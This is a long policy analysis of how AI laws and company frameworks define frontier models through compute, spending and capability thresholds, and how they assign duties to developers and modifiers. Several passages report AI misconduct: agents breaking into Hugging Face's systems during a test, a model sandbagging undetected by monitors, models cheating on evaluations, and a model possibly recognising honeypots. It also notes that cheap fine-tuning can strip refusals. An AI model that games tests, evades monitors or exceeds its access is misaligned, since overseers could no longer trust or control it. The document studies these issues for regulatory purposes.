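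Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have focused on later-stage training of a smaller model. Epoch expected this to be temporary, but a legal test that ranked the two models by compute would have placed the weaker one higher. It is harder to know how often such misrankings occur now, because there are no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026.

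Better methods weaken the link between training compute and ability further every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If a model takes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train this year, an equally capable and equally dangerous model would take about 3.7 × 10^25 next year, which is below the American threshold. After three years it would take about 4 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too.

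Compute is also a poor guide for comparing different kinds of model. Bommasani and colleagues note that models for different media use vastly different amounts. Biden's executive order addressed one such case by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model or what they use it for.

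### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous models trained with more efficient methods, and it covers more ordinary models as training budgets grow. In July 2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq, which cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

In a more detailed forecast from 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated with 90 per cent confidence that by the end of 2028 there would be between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The two forecasts for 10^26 are roughly consistent. Both extrapolate from past growth in spending, so they would be wrong if investment fell sharply or developers built smaller models.

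Many of those models won't be at the frontier when they are released. A company that trains a 10^26 model in 2030 may be four years behind the leaders, but three states would still require it to publish a transparency report. The number of regulated companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, since each leading developer releases several a year.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of new models covered would stay fairly constant, at about 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, which the leading ones keep secret. Developers would therefore lose the early certainty that made compute attractive as a threshold.

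### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose objections to use-based rules were discussed earlier, would base coverage on the developer rather than the model. Their rules would apply to large developers, identified by something like total annual spending on AI research and development.

In their view, much of the danger at a frontier company depends on the company's conduct rather than on any one model: how well it guards its weights and research secrets, what it lets unreleased models do on its own systems, and how it reacts when a model in training starts to deceive people. A rule that applies to the whole company covers all of this, along with models used internally and models that owe their ability to compute at the time of use. Nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model, and the company gains nothing by stopping a training run at 9.9 ×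 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26. The rule exempts a start-up with modest spending, even if it trains one unusually large model.

Banking law already works partly like this. As Bommasani and colleagues mention, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely.

They still oppose company-level thresholds, or at least "generic" ones. They argue that small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models. Even OpenAI and Anthropic might count as small by conventional measures such as headcount. A generic test would also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

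Basing the threshold on AI spending narrows the disagreement, because it would exclude a supermarket chain with a chatbot and include a company with few employees and a vast computing bill. The remaining objection is that it would miss capable models that are cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that new dangers tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives the public some warning. That is a good reason to start with those companies, but it doesn't help once a small company has caught up, which will happen sooner if methods improve quickly.

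California's legislators seem to have followed only part of the advice. Their law uses annual revenue, a customary business measure of the kind Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against, but applies it only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. This excludes companies such as supermarket chains that have high revenue but don't train large AI models.

The revenue test also excludes well-funded developers that have no revenue. A company that had raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, but had no revenue yet, would be a frontier developer in all three states but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework. If it then took in $2 billion in revenue during 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

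The FRONTIER Act's spending test seems designed for such a company but doesn't cover it, because the bill requires both revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because meeting either the revenue or the spending test is enough. Casper and colleagues also recommend independent triggers for cost and compute, because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can use data written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, or synthetic data, which is cheap but takes a great deal of compute.

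### Who may change the numbers

In the more than 60 responses to their draft, Bommasani and colleagues found near-consensus that a fixed threshold will go out of date, even among defenders of compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds and accounting rules every three or six months, which is far more often than under any of the laws.

The EU's procedure is the most flexible. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when the technology requires it. It does this through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. South Korea's figure is set by decree, so the government can change it without the legislature.

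In the American states only the legislature can change the definitions, on advice:

- California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and new ones every year.
- New York's supervisory office will include recommended updates in an annual report from 2028. It can also write rules to implement the act, but nothing in that power mentions the definitions.
- Illinois's emergency management agency will recommend updates from 2029.

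The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the California department to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two, but compute alone can't ensure that "frontier model" means models at the frontier, which is the larger purpose. The legislators said in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that addressing those risks might require another law.

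The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill because the official could not lower them. The restriction would stop an agency from extending its own powers to small companies that Congress meant to leave alone, and Congress could still lower the thresholds itself. But raising the thresholds only helps when they cover too many ordinary models. When dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop, the thresholds have to come down, and that would take an act of Congress each time.

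Developers could still game the threshold after it is revised. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Researchers observed the link between compute and capability while developers had no legal reason to keep compute low. Once crossing 10^26 means audits and fines, a developer near the threshold has a reason to distil, stop a run early, or shift effort from training to use. Each of these can lower the measured training compute without making the model less capable. The largest developers are too far over the threshold to gain much from this, so the distortion should be worst among the companies just behind them.

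Bommasani and colleagues think that if lawmakers use compute at all, they should use it only as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. Of these laws, the EU's comes closest to this approach, because a provider can contest its presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

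## Thresholds based on measured capability

A capability threshold imposes duties on a developer based on what its model can do in tests, regardless of how much compute went into training it. It tracks danger more closely than a threshold based on training compute, but applying it requires testing the model first.

Companies wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use. They are usually part of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer will add certain safeguards before going further, and will hold back if it can't add them. Such a promise is easiest to make early, because a company that thinks the ability is decades away gives up nothing, and one that expects it next year gets a plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve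 developers with published safety policies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Legislators have adopted capability thresholds but let companies set the levels. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which guides developers on complying with the AI Act, goes a little further by requiring a developer that signs it to use measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached.

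### From a threat to a duty

Suppose the San Francisco company from the earlier example wants to know whether its next model would be dangerous in the hands of criminals. It could proceed as follows:

1. It describes a threat scenario, a plausible route from the model to severe harm. In this one, a gang without expert hackers shuts down a hospital network and demands a ransom.
2. It works out which ability the gang lacks. That might be finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software and writing a program to exploit it.
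3. It builds a test of that ability, say 40 flawed programs that the model has never seen.
4. It tries hard to bring out the most the model can do. This is elicitation. The testers switch off the model's refusals, give it hacking tools, vary the instructions and allow many attempts.
5. It sets a safety margin. If the gang would need a model that succeeds on half of such programs, the company might act at 30 per cent, because users may find better methods than the testers did.
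6. Someone with authority compares the result with the threshold and makes a decision.
7. A duty follows, such as keeping the model off the market until the safeguards are strong enough.

Careful testing can't make up for testing the wrong ability. If a ransomware gang's main obstacle is laundering the ransom, testing a model on flawed programs measures an irrelevant ability.

Thresholds also differ in the baseline they use for comparison. In the policies that METR collected, OpenAI's biological threshold counts the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta's threshold depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that only matches a rival's product could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Meta's. As dangerous models spread, a threshold like Meta's gets harder to reach, because no single model adds much to what criminals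 already have.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards.

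GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Later models stayed at that level until August, when the company tested an unreleased model called Astra. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
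- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. Without confirming that Astra had reached it, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent, including in training.

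By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. Astra combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also got from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated Astra Critical and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, and this monitoring takes significant compute.

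The Critical finding affected how OpenAI handled the model, but it wasn't the only cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI says it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks because of that incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

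OpenAI also interpreted its own definition. "Many" critical systems is vague, and the expert-led tests it described concerned a browser and an operating system. It chose the cautious reading, but a company under more commercial pressure might not have. An attorney general who disagreed would have had to prove that the company had broken its own framework, when the company had defined the terms. OpenAI also decided for itself, less than four weeks after the first warning, that the new safeguards were sufficient. (It was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

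### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, describes it as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

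When Anthropic finds that a model has CB-1 capabilities, it adds protections against misuse when the model goes on sale. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it gave the model the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, which it had placed at CB-1 but not CB-2.

In *Claude Fable 5*, its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A yes-or-no threshold treats a model that falls just short of it the same as one that falls far short.

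Anthropic also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. MCNAIR points out that this finding depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, in which a model designs RNA sequences, dated from May. Experiments with human experts are slow, and Anthropic has released several models since May.

Anthropic has also reworded CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes. The old wording referred to assisting expert teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though on its face replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than assisting a team.

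In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model, but he also thought the company's process was "breaking down" and wouldn't reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds. Its February 2026 policy puts more weight on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, from the same unofficial notes. Overall assessments may describe the evidence more honestly, but an outsider can't easily check whether the company has broken a commitment to use good judgment.

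### A threshold set by the government

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government chooses the threshold instead of the developer. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

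Everything after that is voluntary. A developer may ask whether an unfinished model would qualify, though the threshold is secret. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and may help to choose those partners. The order expressly states that it may not be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

Developers can decline the program but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He objects that the NSA decides which models get the label using a test that developers can't see or contest. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can for a federal standard.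 The order lets agencies decide whether to share an assessment with the developer. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't use it to challenge the label in court.

How much this matters depends on what the label leads to. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with broad participation could become an unofficial standard of care, and a company that stayed out might then look careless. The government also has stronger tools. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the government used an export control order in the summer to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. After that, few developers would treat a White House request as entirely optional.

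There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. It also stops developers from training their models on the questions. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks critics overrate what the government is hiding. He argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme is mainly useful for giving officials early notice of what is coming.

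These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. De Mooy points out that for decades export-control rules have set public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials tested the product.

The administration classified both the benchmark and the threshold. It also withheld the unclassified framework for participation (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while open-source developers were largely left out. Federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the scheme by early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin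 could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose who took part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

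### What a test result can prove

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the model succeeds no more than 14 per cent of the time. The table applies the same formula to longer tests and shows what a criminal could achieve with 20 attempts if the true rate were at the upper limit.

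| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Criminal's chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |

A developer can easily run 299 attempts if a computer marks the answers, but would struggle to run 299 trials in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory with the model's help. The formula is also valid only if the attempts are independent and the test resembles the real task. Biological tests probably don't fully meet the second condition, because nobody can ethically test the whole route to a weapon.

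Other results are ambiguous because they depend on how the test is scored. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Models sometimes cheat on these tasks by exploiting a weakness in the test. A scorer can count such a run as a failure or a success, or discard it. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

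If a law imposed duties at a threshold of 24 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how cheating was scored. Either rule is defensible, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work but has shown another worrying ability by finding a way around the test. Legislators could choose a rule in advance, but they would have to foresee how future models will cheat.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts. Its measured success rate would be 5 per cent on a test that allows one attempt, but 64 per cent on a test that allows 20 and has some way of recognising a correct answer. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey describe efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities.

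The record of what resources testers allowed a model to use can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave the limit for one evaluation as a million tokens, but a correction six days later changed this to no limit.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, or sandbag, it did so without being detected by the company's monitors. This shows only that Astra can sandbag when told to, and OpenAI's other tests found it more obedient to safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, Astra never went for honeypots, which are tempting targets placed outside the assigned task, while Sol did in 56 per cent of tests. This could be because Astra is better aligned or because it recognised the trap. It is harder to tell which because OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating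 information in its written reasoning.

Finally, a model can saturate a benchmark, scoring so high that the test no longer measures its ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. If a statute had named ExploitBench as its test, legislators would have had to amend it that summer.

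### Ways to draft the threshold

Legislators could set an absolute level of capability, such as the ability to break out of a hardened browser without human help. Such a level describes the danger directly and does not change as frontier models improve. It can be defined by a benchmark score, which is easy to enforce but becomes outdated as quickly as the benchmark does. It can also be described in words, which remain useful for longer but make the result depend on who interprets terms like "significantly" or "many". Companies mostly prefer verbal descriptions. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is young, and METR found that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks.

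Legislators could also cover models within a set distance of the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic uses a similar comparison to clear its weaker models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

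Comparing a new model with a reference model saves a great deal of testing, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to every model cleared against it. A legal rule based on distance from the frontier has a worse problem, because a dangerous model would drop out of coverage once it was a year behind the best, even though it was just as dangerous as before.

Compute can be used to screen models before they are tested, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended. For the executive order, De Mooy suggests a public compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review, while the tests themselves stay secret. A regulator would also need a power like the EU's to designate models below the screen, in order to catch dangerous models trained with little compute.

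The remaining option is to change the standard of evidence with a "cannot rule out" trigger, under which duties apply unless tests give good reason to think the model lacks the ability. OpenAI used this standard for Astra in August. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company had used it a year earlier, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for help with weapons and released the model under the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3.

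This trigger makes weak tests a reason for caution. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap* argues that without it, the difficulty of measurement biases findings towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The trigger also removes an incentive to skip testing, since a developer that runs no tests can't rule anything out.

But this trigger will cover some harmless models, and more of them as models approach the maximum scores on benchmarks. The safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A law using this trigger would therefore need to specify how much testing is enough.

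### Who should measure, and who has to prove it

The developer knows its own model best and can usually get the best performance from it, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", and want independent auditors to have secure access to confidential information. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly the best current practice, and the next would rely less on what companies tell the auditor.

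A government can keep its tests secret and compare them with classified intelligence about real attackers. Under the executive order, though, the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch the NSA's errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments, since they don't depend on AI companies for money.

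Governments have their own interests too. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story cited by enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The institute tested Astra before release but didn't get Mythos 5.1. The request may have been sensible for American security, but in the meantime it denied one of the world's best-resourced testing bodies access to a leading model.

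Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to use an external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common method of testing. METR's estimates for a single model differ by a factor of more than 20, so a company's choice of evaluator could easily determine the result.

Whoever runs the tests, the law must also establish who bears the burden of proof when the result is unclear. Suppose a duty applies to any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 10 per cent of the time, and the regulator and developer agree to a test of 20 attempts and a 95 per cent confidence standard. If the regulator has to prove that the model's success rate is above 10 per cent, it needs at least five successes. If the developer has to prove that the rate is below 10 per cent, even zero successes isn't enough, because a true rate of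 14 per cent remains plausible. So if the model succeeds between zero and four times, whether the duty applies depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

The developer could settle the matter by running more tests, and 29 consecutive failures by the model would be enough. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, since it can run the tests more cheaply than anyone else and would benefit from running them. If the regulator bears the burden instead, the developer benefits from running short tests and making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

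The argument is weaker for small developers and for tests that need human volunteers, where a rule that looks easy to satisfy could keep a safe model off the market. A legislature could limit the problem by putting the burden only on developers above a compute or spending threshold. It could also require less certainty, such as 50 per cent confidence, which is loosely comparable to the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. At that level, 20 straight failures put the upper limit at 3.4 per cent, and the same developer would win.

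## Who counts as the developer of a modified, copied or released model

Once a threshold identifies a model, a law still has to assign the duties to a person or company. California, New York and Illinois all place them on whoever "trained, or initiated the training of" the model, and the Office of Rep. Trahan summarises the FRONTIER Act in nearly the same words. This wording identifies the developer in the simple case where one company trains a model, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access.

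The wording works less well when a second company also trains the model. Suppose a supermarket chain fine-tunes a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, using 10,000 conversations with customers. Fine-tuning is training, and the state laws add its operations to the original total. Read literally, they make the chain a frontier developer, and its revenue of more than $500 million makes it a large one, which needs a safety framework. Legislators presumably didn't intend this. But if only the original company can count as having trained the model, the law exempts a company that takes published weights and spends a fortune making them better at breaking into computers. The law therefore has to distinguish modifiers that become developers from those that don't.

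### The European one-third rule

The EU has the most precise answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

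An earlier draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission made the final threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more operations on a larger model. People adapting large models would therefore have reached a fixed threshold with much less new data than people adapting small ones.

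Training a base model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a company then trains that model on another 17 trillion tokens, it uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or one sixth of the original compute. The Commission wouldn't normally treat the company as a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute (10^26 FLOP). A model trained from scratch with the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be at five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

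If the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 when the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 when it doesn't. In the example, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification exceeds it 15 times over. So when an original developer keeps its compute figure secret, customers who modify the model can become providers as a result. Many modifiers of open models can avoid this by estimating the compute from the number of parameters, which they can get from the weights, and the number of training tokens, which developers often publish. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30 per cent margin of error, which would put the threshold in the example anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26.

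For an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

Far less compute can change how a model behaves. The supermarket's 10,000 conversations might contain 10 million tokens. Training the 500-billion-parameter model on them takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth as many as the original run. Somebody could use a data set of the same size to train the model to stop refusing criminal requests. Ball accepts that removing safeguards often takes very little computing power. Casper and colleagues write that modest further development of a strong model can also substantially change its capabilities.

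The Commission is aware of this. Its underlying principle mentions systemic risk, the one-third figure is only an indicator, and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so it could in theory pursue someone who had spent a few hundred dollars stripping a model's safeguards. It also says that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its own risk assessment. That division of labour is sensible if both companies follow the AI Act.

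The criterion is harder to apply to successive modifications. It refers to "the modification" in the singular, so if three companies in a row each add 30 per cent of the original compute, arguably none of them becomes a provider, even though the model's total training compute has almost doubled.

### Substantial modification and substantial alteration

The FRONTIER Act's test is "substantial modification". The compute used for such a modification counts towards the 10^26 threshold, and the developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys the modified model. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the criteria, and could copy the European fraction or base them on what the modified model can do. California's SB 1047 had a separate compute threshold for further training of a model it already covered.

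Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute offers to state legislatures, takes a different approach because the bill concerns compensation. It makes the frontier developer the "manufacturer" of its model for the purposes of product liability. The developer escapes only if someone else has made a "substantial alteration", which has two elements:

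- The change materially altered the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model.
- The change was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to attach responsibility to it.

Routine fine-tuning doesn't qualify, and neither does a modification if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would enable it. The developer has to prove both elements on the balance of probabilities.

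The table applies the three tests to changes to the 3 × 10^26 model. The entries for the FRONTIER Act are guesses, since nobody has written the criteria.

| Change by another company | Does it become a provider in the EU? | Substantial modification under the FRONTIER Act? | Does the original developer escape under the Future of Life Institute's bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on customer service, 3 × 10^19 FLOP | No | Probably not | No |
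| Fine-tuning that removes refusals, 3 × 10^19 FLOP | Not on the compute test | Depends on the criteria | No, if it should have foreseen the removal |
| Training that makes the model much better at finding software flaws, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No, unless the base model's compute is unknown | Probably | Only if the improvement was unforeseeable and caused the harm |
| Further training that barely changes the model, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, on the compute test | Depends on the criteria | No |

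The European test is the only one of the three that a company can apply by simple arithmetic before it starts work, which matters to a business deciding whether to adapt a model. But it works badly in the second and fourth rows, where the amount of compute used is a poor guide to danger. The Future of Life Institute's test handles those cases better, but nobody can be sure of its result until a court has ruled on what was foreseeable.

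The institute justifies its approach partly on the grounds that developers hold information no one else has. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on a developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, since it has the records. It is a weaker reason when a stranger has altered a downloaded copy, because the developer may never see the stranger's data or code. Still, the developer chose to publish the model, and the victim would be even less able to prove what the stranger did.

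The bill judges foreseeability at the time of release or the last update. As an awkward side effect, a developer that learns of a new way to misuse its model and then updates the model can arguably no longer call that misuse unforeseeable.

The European test is also harder to apply when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the interface for using a model on the developer's servers. The customer supplies the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The European Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If the Commission decides that the developer made it, the customer does not become a provider, however much compute the fine-tuning uses.

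### Copies made by distillation

A company that distils another company's model trains a new model on the original model's outputs, without using its weights. The distilling company is the new model's developer under all the state laws, but if the new model falls below the compute threshold, as in the earlier example, nobody owes any duties for it.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data towards the student model's total, including answers that the student's developer later discards, but it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Casper and colleagues would count both. They would let a developer estimate the compute from market prices if it bought the answers from an outside company and doesn't know the actual figure.

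Tsalidis defines a frontier model by what it can do, which partly avoids the problem. The definition covers a model that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. A capable student model meets that test regardless of its compute, but many much weaker models might meet it too.

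The bill also makes the developer of any "foundation or base model from which the model was derived" a manufacturer, alongside the company that built on it. If a student model counts as derived from its teacher model, a company whose model a rival distilled in breach of contract could be named as a manufacturer of the copy, though it would have a strong argument that it never contributed to the rival's work. A drafter could remove the doubt by limiting the clause to developers that released their weights or agreed to the distillation.

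### Partners, subsidiaries and buyers

When several organisations train a model together as a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider in the EU, though the consortium itself may be. If one company commissions a model from another and sells it, the European Commission treats only the first company as the provider. Under the American wording, both appear to be developers, because the contractor "trained" the model and its client "initiated" the training.

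Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that partners can't each stop just short of a threshold. This doesn't help when there is no partnership. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unconnected company downloads them and adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the second company has apparently trained a frontier model, although it did less than a fifth of the training, and the first company has not. In the EU, the first company remains the only provider, because the second used less than a third of the original compute.

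A company could also do its training in a subsidiary with no sales. The state laws include affiliates' revenue, so the subsidiary counts as large, and has heavier duties, if its parent is large. But those duties still fall on the subsidiary, because it did the training, and the state may struggle to collect a penalty from it if it has no assets.

Tsalidis also counts a parent company as a developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. The definition exempts passive investors and lenders, as well as individual board members without that authority. This is fair to a pension fund with a few shares, but it also gives a controlling owner a reason not to ask how its subsidiary tests models.

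The sale of a developer raises similar problems. If a buyer acquires the whole company, that company remains the developer, and the buyer's revenue will eventually count towards its size. If the buyer acquires only the weights, it hasn't trained the model, while the seller that did can no longer monitor or withdraw it and may soon close down. The institute's bill covers this case because its definition includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A similar phrase would improve the state laws.

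### Developers in other countries

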